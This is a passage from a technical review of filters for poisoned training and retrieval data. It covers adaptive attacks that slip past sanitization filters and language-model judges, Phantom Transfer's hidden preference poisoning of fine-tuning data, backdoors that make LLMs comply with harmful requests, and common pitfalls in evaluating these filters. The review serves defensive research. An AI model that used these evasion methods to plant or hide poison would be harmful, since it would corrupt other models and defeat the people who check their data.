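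Filters can remove rare facts as well as rare styles. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests what models know about obscure subjects, using questions drawn from web pages that a standard quality classifier rejects. It uses these pages because they contain facts that appear in only a handful of documents.

### The same words in two collections

A word can be rare in one collection and ordinary in another, so the same filter can work well on the first and fail on the second. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, compared two retrieval collections, one with 96,561 Wikipedia articles and the other with 67,941 questions and answers from a computer security forum. The planted documents gave instructions for things like bypassing a login. He describes five ways to detect them:

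- *Semantic drift* measures how far a document's embedding lies from the average for the collection, using cosine similarity.
- *Keyword anomaly* measures how rare the document's words are on average.
- *Temporal pattern analysis* looks for a document that searches suddenly begin to return often. Thornton didn't test this, because it requires a system that has been running for some time.
- *Query pattern differential*, or QPD, is the share of a document's retrievals that come from sensitive questions. A document that nine sensitive questions and one harmless question retrieve scores 0.9.
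- *Co-retrieval clustering* looks for documents that appear together in search results unusually often.

A word's rarity is usually calculated as log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. If "bypass" appeared in 50 of the 96,561 Wikipedia articles, its rarity would be about 7.6. If it appeared in 5,000 of the security posts, its rarity would be about 2.6. An attacker's vocabulary therefore raises a document's score much more among Wikipedia articles than among security posts. Thornton calls the opposite effect, in which such words stand out less in a technical collection, keyword camouflage.

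The table gives the best F1 score for each of the four methods he tested.

| Method | Wikipedia | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| QPD | 0.632 | 0.171 |
| Keyword anomaly | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Semantic drift | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Co-retrieval clustering | 0.182 | 0.003 |

Premise 3 seems to hold fairly well for keywords on Wikipedia but not in the security forum, where genuine posts use the same words as the poison. QPD depends less on vocabulary and lost the least. It would still tend to flag a genuine guide to recovering a locked account, because people would find it mainly through sensitive questions.

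At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, QPD caught 66.7% of the planted documents on Wikipedia and 16.7% in the security forum. Thornton estimates that it would raise fewer than ten alerts a day, few enough for people to review. But his daily figures equal the false-positive rate multiplied by the size of the collection, so they apply only if the system scores every document once a day.

Thornton calls the detection results exploratory, and some of them are inconsistent. For keyword anomaly in the security forum, he reports 66.7% recall with 68 false alarms. Those figures imply an F1 of at least about 0.05, the value if the method caught two of three planted documents, but the best F1 he reports for it is 0.010. The general point about vocabulary is plausible without the exact figures, but his results aren't reliable enough for choosing a threshold.

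### Limiting the damage

Developers can *quarantine* flagged records, keeping them out of the dataset until somebody has checked them. In a retrieval collection, developers can restore a genuine document at any time, but users can't retrieve it until then. For training data, they have to finish checking before the training run. If there are too many records to check in time, the unchecked ones are left out of training, just as if they had been deleted.

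Some defenders try to repair flagged images instead of discarding them. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes methods that use generative models to remove possible triggers from a picture so that developers can still train on it. These methods require extra computation and may erase a real but unusual detail from a clean picture.

*Down-weighting* keeps flagged records but reduces their effect on training. The developers multiply each record's loss by a weight w, so the model minimises

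w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + … + wₙ × lossₙ

Ten flagged records with a weight of 0.1 count about as much as one unflagged record. If a backdoor's strength depended only on the total weight of the poisoned documents, 250 of them would count as 25, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But 2,500 would count as 250, which was enough for the attack to succeed. A rare genuine record that was wrongly flagged would also lose nine-tenths of its influence, and the model might then fail to learn from the only example of its kind.

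Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method described in the same survey, picks out records with a low loss early in training, which are likely to be poisoned, and later trains the model to unlearn them. Unlearning works like giving a record a negative weight, so unlearning a genuine record flagged by mistake may do more harm than deleting it.

A slower second check can re-examine only the records that the first filter flagged. At 20 milliseconds per record, GradSentry's fastest time, one processor could check the 10 million flagged web pages in a little over two days, instead of 230 days for the full billion. Suppose this second check caught 90% of the poisoned pages it processed and flagged 1% of the clean ones. About 223 poisoned pages and 100,000 clean ones would remain flagged. Precision would rise from 0.0025% to about 0.2%, while overall recall would fall from 99% to 89%. This calculation assumes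 that the two filters' errors are independent, but both might well flag a page in a rare dialect.

Developers can also set a separate threshold for each source. If a filter flags the most unusual 1% of each source, a forum in a regional dialect loses 1% of its pages rather than half. Thornton's results suggest that security documents need their own threshold too. However, a small source may have too few records to show what is normal there, and an attacker who writes most of a source can make the poison look normal. Attackers can also plant poison in whichever source has the loosest threshold.

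*CuraWeb* (2026) describes a similar adjustment to the rules of a web pipeline. Its developers sampled the pages that each rule removed, measured how many were low-quality, then dropped five rules and relaxed others. One rule required at least 80% of a page's characters to be letters, which removed scientific text with many formulas, so they lowered the minimum to 26%. In their samples, 90% of the pages that the revised rules removed were low-quality, and the rules kept 90% to 95% of the high-quality pages. Relaxing a rule also lets through any poisoned text that resembles the text it used to remove, and *CuraWeb*'s quality figures don't show how much poison gets through.

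The remaining option is a trusted reference set. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) assumes defenders have a few clean samples from the same distribution as the clean training data. *SAGE* (2026) cleans poisoned training data by measuring its similarity to verified examples. How well such a set protects rare records depends on its size.

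If a kind of record makes up 0.1% of the clean data, a random reference set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none. A filter that uses the distance to the fifth nearest neighbour needs at least five records of that kind in the set. The defenders would have to verify about 9,150 records for a 95% chance of including that many. They could instead add examples of rare kinds, but only of the kinds they already know.

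## Poison made to look ordinary

The false positives described so far occur even when nobody is trying to fool the filter. Premise 4 is that an attacker who knows about the filter cannot remove the difference between poisoned and clean records without losing the poison's effect. Researchers test this premise with *adaptive attacks*, whose designers know what kind of filter the poison has to pass.

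### Spam and film reviews with 3% poison

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018; journal version 2022) tested the premise on linear classifiers. The attacker wanted to lower a classifier's overall accuracy and could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender used one of five filters to remove the most unusual 5% of records in each class. Two were the sphere and slab filters that Steinhardt and colleagues had studied in 2017. The other three scored a record by its distance to its fifth nearest neighbour, by its loss under a model trained on all the data, or by how far it lay outside the main directions in which the data vary.

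The attacker didn't know which of five filters the defender would choose, so Koh and colleagues judged each attack by the filter that limited it most. Even so, the best attack raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. The IMDB dataset had 25,000 clean reviews and 750 poisoned ones. A filter that removes 5% of them discards almost 1,300, enough to include most of the poison, but the filters removed mainly clean reviews. None of the older attacks they tried succeeded against all five filters, which the designers of those attacks had mostly ignored.

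The filters failed in two ways. Small groups of records can easily influence the nearest-neighbour, loss and main-directions filters. Near-identical poisoned records are close neighbours of one another, and their loss is low because a model tends to fit repeated records more closely than lone ones. The sphere and slab filters are harder to influence, because 3% of the data can barely move a class centroid. But the region they allowed was large enough to contain harmful records, and the poison stayed inside it.

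Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker can bunch the poison together without weakening the attack on common two-class linear models. If many scattered poisoned records can produce a certain model, then copies of only two records, one per class, can produce it too, without increasing the total number of poisoned records. The proof assumes that the region the filter allows is fixed and convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't solve the problem, since near-copies work almost as well.

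Some filters still helped. Without the sphere filter's limit on distance, an attacker could change the model almost freely. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points. The nearest-neighbour filter had almost no effect, although a similar one had worked well for Paudice and colleagues. Theirs measured distances only to trusted records, so poisoned records could not make one another look normal.

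The damage depended on the dataset as much as on the filter. On the handwritten 1s and 7s, 3% poison had no appreciable effect, and on the dog and fish photos it raised the error only from 1% to 8%, which agrees with the certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues. Koh and colleagues suspect that the two text datasets are easier to attack because they have more dimensions and their classes are harder to separate, but they call this an open question. They also assumed that nobody reads the data. The poisoned emails and reviews were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any sensible text, so a human reviewer might have noticed them.

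### Poisoned images among the clean ones

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, tested filters that use a neural network's learned features, such as spectral signatures and activation clustering. They added a small white square to 5% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and in a set of German traffic signs. When they trained the models normally, spectral signatures left at most 2.4% of the poisoned images in the data, and the backdoor worked at most 1.5% of the time after retraining. When they trained the models to produce similar features for poisoned and clean images, spectral signatures left 47% to 69% of the poisoned images, and the backdoor worked 90% to 97% of the time. With activation clustering, the backdoor still worked 74% to 96% of the time, even though the researchers always removed the cluster with the higher share of poison.

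On the traffic signs, spectral signatures did worse than chance. The filter removed about 69% of the images under the attacker's label but left at least 54% of the poison. Removing the same number at random would have left about 31%.

This attacker is unusually powerful, because changing how a model encodes images requires control over its training. A defender who trains the screening model from scratch isn't exposed to this attack, but one who uses somebody else's model might be.

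In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022; not the team behind ONION) considered an attacker who controls only the data. Their two adaptive attacks weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so the model must still use the image's ordinary content as well as the trigger. The trigger also varies between images, which helps keep the poisoned images from forming a single cluster.

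They compared these with six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned images, or about 0.3% of the training set. The filters were spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE and SCAn, which tests whether the embeddings of images with the same label look like a mixture of two groups. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images that each filter removed.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
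|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint overlay (Blend) | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| Small patch (BadNet) | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Trigger made for each image (ISSBA) | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| Trigger made for each image (Dynamic) | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 |
| Correct labels (CL) | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| One source class (TaCT) | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adaptive overlay | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
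| Adaptive patch | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SPECTRE removed almost all the poison from every ordinary attack and almost none from the adaptive ones. After filtering and retraining, the adaptive overlay attack still succeeded 62% to 78% of the time, and the adaptive patch attack succeeded 93% to 98% of the time. Activation clustering was unreliable even against ordinary attacks. Each figure is an average over three runs, so a value near 33% probably means the filter caught nearly everything in one run and nothing in the other two.

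The poison still differed from the clean data, though far less than in ordinary attacks. The researchers found this difference because they knew which images were poisoned and could look for the flat boundary that best separated the two groups. A defender doesn't have that knowledge, and filters that work without it fail once the difference is smaller than the natural differences among clean images.

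### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) tested filters on poisoned training data for language models in which even an informed reader struggles to find anything wrong. It builds on *subliminal learning*, a 2025 finding that a model can pick up another model's preferences by training on its output, even when the text has nothing to do with those preferences. In the original experiments, this seemed to work only when both models started from the same base model, but the Phantom Transfer attack worked between different families of models.

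The researchers used the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset. They had a model that secretly favoured a subject write short answers to the prompts, then discarded answers that seemed to refer to the subject. The four main subjects were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The remaining records look harmless. In one from the UK dataset, the prompt is to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit and the answer is "59°". The researchers then fine-tuned other models on the answers and asked each one roughly 50 questions about its favourite things. The models often named the chosen subject, whereas models trained on a clean version of the data almost never did.

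To show that their filters were reasonable, the researchers first ran them on known attacks. In one control dataset, the poisoned records contained an odd trigger word, "BadMagick". A word-frequency filter, which flags words that are much more common than in a reference dataset, caught all of these records with no false positives. A language model judge also caught them all, with a false-positive rate of 6%. In another test, a judge that knew the attacker's code separated 1,035 answers with hidden messages from 1,035 ordinary ones without error.

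The same kinds of filter caught almost none of the Phantom Transfer poison. The word-frequency filter flagged 4.1% to 5.1% of it, or up to 5.4% when the reference was a clean version of the same dataset. The judge flagged 0.1% to 1.2%, and a judge given the subject and an explanation of the attack flagged 1.4% to 5.8%. These rates are about what the filters would flag in clean data. In the study's clean dataset, the word-frequency filter flagged 3.6%, and the judge without that information flagged 7.8%, more than in any poisoned dataset.

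The next table gives the percentage of questions on which GPT-4.1 mini named the chosen subject after each defence.

| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | UK | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 78 | 66 | 36 | 59 |
| Isolation forest | 68 | 50 | 32 | 76 |
| SPECTRE | 82 | 56 | 36 | 57 |
| Spectral signatures | 78 | 72 | 36 | 65 |
| Activation clustering | 64 | 56 | 30 | 49 |
| Informed judge | 68 | 46 | 32 | 55 |
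| Classifier trained on the poison | 56 | 34 | 36 | 0 |
| Rewriting every answer | 24 | 32 | 52 | 22 |

With about 50 questions per figure, differences of about ten points could be due to chance. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the judge and from rewriting as marginal, but this seems to understate the effect of rewriting. Averaged over the four subjects and two student models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting lowered the rate from 58% to 36%, which is still far above the rate after training on clean data.

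### What the Phantom Transfer tests can show

Unless stated otherwise, every record in the study's datasets was poisoned. Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest all compare records with the rest of the dataset, so they had no clean records for comparison, and any records they kept were poisoned. Their failure was therefore almost guaranteed, and it doesn't show how they would perform if the same poison made up 5% of an otherwise clean dataset.

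The judge's failure is also less surprising given that the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to check every answer three times while preparing the poison, and had discarded any it flagged as suspicious. This is realistic, because an attacker can do the same with any public model. But a different or stronger judge might have caught more.

The most informative failures came from the filters that had a reference outside the dataset. The word-frequency filter compared the data with a clean version and still found nothing useful. The classifier learned from samples of the poison, a large advantage that real defenders would lack. It sorted records into clean and the four kinds of poison with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

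That small advantage, though too faint to identify one poisoned record, could still be enough to show that something is wrong with the dataset as a whole. In 1,000 records, guessing would give about 200 correct answers, plus or minus 13, while this classifier would give about 300. This use would require samples of the poison, and the signal would weaken if most of the dataset were clean.

The attack also needs a large share of the data to be poisoned. In tests with the Catholicism data, 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The effect depended on the share of poisoned records rather than their number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. An outsider who slips 250 documents into a large collection would probably achieve nothing this way, but someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset, or the model that generates it, could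 succeed.

Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, in which mentions of Reagan made a model favour Catholicism. The effect survived both the informed judge and rewriting, though only half of the 50,000 records were clean. The reverse version, with Catholicism as the trigger, worked much worse, so attackers can't use just any pair of subjects.

Nobody knows exactly which features of the text carry the preference. The researchers suggest that models learn common associations between subjects and subtle habits of wording during pretraining. Open-ended prompts, which leave more freedom in the wording, produced a stronger effect, which fits this explanation. The researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

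### When a detector learns from the data it screens

An attacker can also change what the filter classifies as normal. Masking does this within a single batch. If developers keep refitting a detector on the data it recently accepted, the change can build up over time.

Security researchers studied this problem before large language models existed. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examines a detector that learns the normal pattern of traffic in large computer networks and flags deviations from it. An attacker who can add traffic while the detector is learning can make it miss a later attack. The paper tests several ways of doing this and develops a defence. The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates how many harmless-looking records an attacker would need to mislead three other detectors, including one based on the local outlier factor.

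How far a detector can drift depends heavily on the attacker's share of the data. Suppose a filter accepts any record within a distance r of the current average, then computes a new average from the batch it has just accepted. The clean records average 0, and a share p of each batch is poison at the edge of the allowed range. If the current average is m, the next one is p(m + r). It stops moving when

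m = pr / (1 − p)

With r = 10 and 10% poison, the average moves by only 1.1, so the filter accepts values up to about 11 instead of 10. With 50% poison, the average approaches 10, and the filter accepts values up to almost 20. By then, the clean records are close to the opposite edge of the allowed range, and the filter starts to reject some of them, which lets the poison move the average further. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives more general limits for such detectors, covering attackers who control all or part of the traffic and defenders who cap the false-positive rate.

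A developer who refits a filter on every new web crawl, or on each month's user feedback, faces the same risk. Comparing new records with a fixed trusted set prevents the drift, but genuine records will look more and more unusual as language and topics change. Developers could update the trusted set by hand, but this would require more checking.

### What the attacker has to know

The adaptive attacks succeeded with knowledge that real attackers may not have. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method. The researchers also tested the attacks when the defender used a training method the attacker didn't expect, either training for a single pass or using a different loss function. The attacks still worked against four of the five filters, but the loss filter now reduced the damage substantially. That filter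 scores records with the defender's own model, so an attacker needs a good guess about that model to evade it.

Secrecy does little to protect filters that don't depend on such a guess. The code for many filters is public, so an attacker can test poison against them in private. Qi and colleagues' attacker controlled only a small part of the training data. Koh and colleagues' attacker didn't need to know which of the five filters was in use, because the poison was designed to pass them all.

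### What blending in costs

Hiding poison can weaken it. Qi and colleagues measured this by adding increasing amounts of camouflage, in the form of extra planted images, to their overlay attack. With the least camouflage, the backdoor worked 89% of the time before filtering, and SPECTRE removed 67% of the poisoned images. At the level used in their main tests, the backdoor worked 77% of the time before filtering, and SPECTRE removed 7%. With the most camouflage, SPECTRE removed none, but the backdoor worked only 57% of the time. In the main tests, the attacker also had to plant two or three times as many images as without camouflage.

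The attackers couldn't make up for this by adding more poison. As the number of mislabelled images approached 1,000, the model learned the trigger so strongly that the filters began to detect the poison again. So filters that miss a small attack can still limit the size of a hidden one. That helps less when a small attack is enough, and the adaptive patch still worked 97.5% of the time with 150 mislabelled images.

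Other results suggest that stealth doesn't have to weaken an attack. In theory, Koh and colleagues' attacker could bunch the poison together without making it less effective. Draganov and colleagues also generated answers by shifting a model's internal activations towards a subject, and left in the answers that openly praised it. In most settings, these datasets had less effect than the ones in which nobody could find the subject, a result the researchers found confusing. How suspicious a record looks may be a poor guide to how much it changes a model.

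### Several filters together

Using several filters can make an attack harder if the filters measure different things. The sphere and slab filters together protected the handwritten digits better than the sphere filter alone. Without the slab filter, Koh and colleagues' attack raised the error on the digits from 0.7% to 4% with 1% poison.

The four filters that Qi and colleagues tested all look for groups in a model's learned features, so an attack that breaks up those groups defeats all four. Even if no two filters had caught the same image, together they would have removed at most 20% of the poison from the adaptive overlay attack and 10% from the adaptive patch attack. A filter that examined the pixels or counted recurring patterns might have done better, but Qi and colleagues didn't test one.

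Each added filter also has its own false positives. Five filters that each flag 5% of clean records would together flag between 5% and 25% of them, depending on how much their flags overlap.

### Checks that don't depend on appearance

Provenance is useful against poison that looks normal, because a supplier can be suspicious even if the records aren't. Koh and colleagues describe an early example from 2008, in which Cretu and colleagues used each record's arrival time, reasoning that an attack would occupy only a short part of a long collection period. A patient attacker could spread the poison out, but would need access for the whole period.

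Phantom Transfer depends on the share of poison in the data, so another possible check is to limit how much of a fine-tuning dataset any one supplier can provide. Draganov and colleagues recommend tracking provenance but didn't test it, so how well such a limit would work hasn't been measured. The limit would fail if one attacker posed as several suppliers. Trusting a source can also backfire, because poison that gets into its data may face no further checks.

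Developers can also test the finished model for unwanted behaviour, regardless of how its training records looked. Draganov and colleagues tried this on models with the Reagan preference. They asked each model direct questions and had a second model judge whether something seemed wrong. The second model flagged a problem in 100% of the evaluations of poisoned models, but also in 30% of those of a clean model. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another at length, gave the poisoned and clean models similar scores.

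Direct questioning worked much less well on the version with a trigger, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never use it. Even a successful test shows only that the model has a problem, not which records caused it. Since every record in this dataset looks harmless, the developers might have to discard all of it and train again.

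## How filters are tested

Researchers can check which records a filter removed, or they can train a model on the records it kept and test whether that model is safe and still useful. The two tests can give different results. For instance, TraceGuard caught most of the ToxicTextCLIP poison, but the attack worked about as often as before. A backdoor can also fail even when the filter misses dozens of poisoned records.

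### What each measure hides

AUROC measures how well a filter ranks poisoned records above clean ones, but the filter also needs a threshold above which it flags records. If every poisoned record scored 0.2 and every clean one 0.1, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would catch nothing.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found a real case much like this when they trained a filter to detect documents planted in a medical retrieval collection. The planted documents were much shorter than the genuine ones, and the filter caught them all. When the researchers made the planted documents as long as the genuine ones, the AUROC was still 0.953, but the filter missed 98.6% of them at its usual threshold. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean documents, it missed 32%. The filter had learned to treat short documents as suspicious, so the lengthened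 ones scored below its usual threshold, though usually still above clean documents. When the researchers removed document length from the filter's inputs, it missed only 2.6% at its usual threshold.

A filter with a lower AUROC can catch more poison at a tolerable false-positive rate than one with a higher AUROC. Suppose filter A scores half of the poison above every clean record and scores the other half no differently from clean records, which gives it an AUROC of 0.75. Filter B has an AUROC of 0.90, and its scores for poisoned and clean records follow bell curves of equal width. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, filter A catches 50% of the poison and filter B catches about 3%.

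Recall at a fixed low false-positive rate would show that difference, but measuring it takes a lot of clean data. A filter that flags none of 3,000 clean records could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about 0.1%, which would mean wrongly flagging about a million pages in a billion-page crawl.

F1 depends on the poison rate, just as precision does. A filter that catches all the poison and flags 8.9% of clean records has an F1 of 0.19 when 1% of the data is poisoned, 0.71 at 10% and 0.96 at 50%. F1 also counts a missed poisoned record and a wrongly removed clean record as equally bad, although the two errors are rarely equally harmful.

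The attack success rate after retraining is closer to what a defender cares about, but it means little without the untampered model's rate as a baseline. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models complied with harmful requests when a trigger was in the prompt. One backdoor raised the rate from 16% to 91% in LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, but only from 83% to 90% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, because the untampered Mistral model already complied with most of the requests. A perfect filter could therefore leave Mistral with an attack success rate of about 83%, only 7 percentage points lower than a useless filter would.

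Some attacks rarely succeed even without filtering. In the same study, a trigger meant to change the sentiment of a model's answers worked only 5% of the time on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, so a low success rate after filtering would not be evidence that the filter had helped.

A filter can remove rare records without lowering accuracy on ordinary tasks, and accuracy also varies between training runs. Zhao and colleagues ran GraCeFul on a trivia dataset, FreebaseQA, with four attacks. GraCeFul sorted every record correctly each time, so all four models learned from 4,500 clean records. Three of them scored between 62% and 63% on normal questions, but the fourth scored 54.6%, a difference that filtering errors can't explain.

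### Three filters on one dataset

Zhao and colleagues compared GradSentry with GraCeFul and CUBE, both of which cluster records. In one of their datasets, WebQA, they poisoned 340 of the 3,401 training questions with a rare-token trigger.

They report recall and F1, which are enough to work out the precision. For GradSentry, the recall was 1 and the F1 was 0.715:

precision = (F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.715 / 1.285 ≈ 0.556

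GradSentry therefore flagged about 611 records, of which 340 were poisoned and 271 were clean. Those 271 are 8.9% of the clean records. The table gives the same calculation for the other two filters, along with results that Zhao and colleagues report directly.

| | GradSentry | GraCeFul | CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Precision | 56% | 100% | 35% |
| F1 | 71.5% | 93.9% | 52.3% |
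| Clean records removed | 8.9% | 0% | 20.3% |
| Attack success after retraining | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy after retraining | 39.7% | 39.4% | 38.7% |
| Records kept in a clean-only test | 89.4% | 52.5% | 79.5% |
| Filtering time | 99 s | 194 s | 257 s |

GradSentry and CUBE tie for the highest recall, but GraCeFul has by far the highest F1 and CUBE has the lowest. Attack success fell from 84.6% to zero with all three filters, so it can't be used to rank them. The differences in accuracy are too small to matter, since a one-point gap could easily be chance even on a test of 2,000 questions.

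The filters rank differently again on the clean-only test, where GraCeFul comes last. GraCeFul divides the records into two clusters and discards the smaller one. When the data contained poison, the smaller cluster was all poison, so GraCeFul removed no clean records. Without poison, it still discarded the smaller cluster, which held about 1,600 genuine questions. CUBE did worst on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, where it kept 56.8% of the clean records. GraCeFul kept 77.6% and GradSentry 99.9%.

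The best filter therefore depends on how likely the data is to be poisoned. If one dataset in 20 were poisoned like WebQA and the rest were clean, GraCeFul would remove an average of 45% of the clean records and GradSentry about 11%. A defender who knew that a dataset contained this attack might reasonably prefer GraCeFul. It missed 39 poisoned records, which were evidently too few for the backdoor to work. That isn't a wide margin, because Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attack needed only 50 to 90 poisoned records.

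### Choices that decide the result

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE remove 1.5 times the estimated number of poisoned records, so a wrong estimate can make them perform badly. If a defender estimates 500 poisoned records and there are only 50, the filter removes 750 records and its precision is at most 6.7%. If the defender estimates 50 and there are 500, it removes 75 and its recall is at most 15%. Tests in which researchers give the filter the correct number don't reveal either problem.

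Other filters need clean reference data, and testing them with too little can make them look worse than they are. Kumar and Sahaym tested DRS, which looks for documents that deviate in directions where clean documents hardly vary. In an early draft, they fitted it to 199 clean documents, fewer than the 384 numbers in each embedding, and it flagged 94.5% of the clean medical documents. After they corrected this error and used more documents, it flagged 3.5%.

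A threshold can also flag more records than its designer intended. The threshold for DRS was supposed to flag 1% of clean documents, but even after the correction it flagged 10.3% on average across four collections. Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect when they computed GradSentry's score from a layer in the middle of the model. The automatic threshold flagged every record, for an F1 of 18.2%. The best possible threshold for the same scores gave an F1 of 95.4%, but choosing it requires already knowing which records are poisoned.

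Testing a filter at a single poison rate can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues varied the rate from 1% to 90%, and GradSentry's recall was 100% throughout. Its average F1 was 98.8% at rates above 50%, where CUBE and GraCeFul fell to 50% or less, but 82.4% at rates of 5% or below. Some of GradSentry's drop at low rates occurs because the same false positive rate gives lower precision when fewer samples are poisoned.

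#### Which attacks the test includes

A filter may do well in a test because the poisoned documents have an obvious flaw. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences for retrieval systems. At least eight used planted documents that contained the target question word for word, and another five used documents easy to recognise by their length or repeated text.

Researchers tested a rule like Jung and colleagues', which checks only whether a document contains a copy of the question. On PoisonedRAG's documents for Natural Questions, the rule caught all the poisoned documents and flagged 2.5% of clean ones. RAGuard, a published filter that uses a document's predictability and its similarity to the question, missed 19% of the poisoned documents and flagged 6.5% of clean ones. When the researchers removed the question from the poisoned documents, RAGuard missed 76% of them, although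 the retriever still returned 93% of these altered documents.

These results come from a small study that used 40 evaluation questions per collection and mostly tested the researchers' own versions of other people's filters. They also ran the released code for TrustRAG's first stage, which did much better. It removed 99.6% of the planted documents when they contained the question and 98.0% when they didn't, because it looks for similar documents rather than a copied question.

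Adaptive attacks can change the result even more. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own filter against an attacker who could submit up to 500 altered versions of each document and learn only whether each version got through. The share of poison the filter missed rose from 3.0% to 97.7%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their adaptive test of GradSentry was not exhaustive. A stronger attacker could search directly for records that have low GradSentry scores but still plant the backdoor.

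An attacker benefits from getting past a filter only if the poison still works. In another of Kumar and Sahaym's tests, the filter missed every planted document that the retriever returned. But the changes that hid the documents from the filter also made them harder to retrieve. The retriever returned only 18% of them, so the other 82% could not have affected an answer.

#### Controls

If a filter catches nothing, the researchers may have set it up badly. Draganov and colleagues ruled this out for two of their filters by first running them on poison with an obvious trigger word.

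The attack needs a similar check, to confirm that it works when there is no defence. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the Phantom attack on five standard question sets without any defence, and it never succeeded, so any defence would have looked perfect against it there. In Kim and colleagues' tests, by contrast, Phantom's documents filled 96% of the places open to them.

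#### Clean data and computing cost

Zhang, Xin and colleagues also show that attacks succeed less often when the collection contains more correct documents. Without a filter, the version of PoisonedRAG that doesn't need a copy of the retriever succeeded 62% of the time on the original Natural Questions collection, but only 11% of the time after they added more documents with correct answers. The most resilient attack's success rate fell from 88% to 50%. A real collection may contain many correct documents about a popular subject and only one about an obscure subject, so neither the original nor the reduced success rates apply to every question.

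A test can't show whether a filter distinguishes poisoned documents from clean ones if the search results contain too few clean ones. When Kumar and Sahaym gave TrustRAG's first stage the top five documents for each of 100 questions, all five were poisoned for 86 of the questions. TrustRAG removed 99% of the poisoned documents, but it left no documents for 84 questions.

A filter that works well may still be too slow to use. On one ordinary processor, Kumar and Sahaym measured 0.4 milliseconds per question for DRS, 125 for TrustRAG's first stage, and 503 for a perplexity filter. A filter that checks whether documents contradict one another took 7.3 seconds.

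For training data, how quickly running time grows with the number of records also matters. GradSentry scores records one at a time, so ten times as many records take about ten times as long. GraCeFul's clustering may compare every pair of records, which would mean a hundred times as many comparisons. The 95-second difference on WebQA is therefore a poor guide to the difference on a million records.

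### What the shared benchmarks found

Researchers often test a new filter against a few older ones on data they chose themselves. Shared benchmarks compare many methods under the same conditions, but they also have gaps.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the largest benchmark for image backdoors. Its code includes 20 attacks and 32 defences. The results cover 11,492 attack-defence pairings across four image datasets, four types of model and poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, most defences weakened the backdoors in one standard model without a large loss of accuracy. Most did considerably worse on Tiny ImageNet, the largest of the four datasets, with 100,000 training images in 200 classes.

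All five measures in BackdoorBench score the trained model. One of them, the defence effectiveness rate, combines the fall in attack success with the loss of accuracy:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

where any negative fall counts as zero. If a filter lowers attack success from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 90%, the DER is (0.90 − 0.03 + 1) / 2, or 0.935. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5. Against an attack that works only 20% of the time, even a perfect defence gets just 0.6, so a low DER can mean a weak attack rather than a weak defence. None of the five measures counts the clean records that a filter removes.

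Attack success usually rose with the poison rate against activation clustering, spectral signatures and several other defences that filter data. This is compatible with the finding that rare poison is harder to detect, because a filter can catch a larger share of the poison at a higher rate and still leave more of it in the data. On CIFAR-10, a filter that misses 80% of the poison at a rate of 0.1% leaves 40 poisoned images, while one that misses 10% at a rate of 10% leaves 500.

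BackdoorLLM is a similar benchmark for language models. It covers eight attacks, seven defences and six models in more than 200 experiments, though only some of the attacks work by poisoning data. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that existing defences are largely ineffective, especially against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. A high attack success rate can also be misleading for these backdoors, as it was with Mistral.

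For retrieval, Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions. They report that detection-based defences had "negligible impact" on most attacks. Defences that combined detection with other changes, such as different prompts, did better but gave only partial protection. The benchmark is older than GuardRAG, so it can't show how well the newest clustering filters work.

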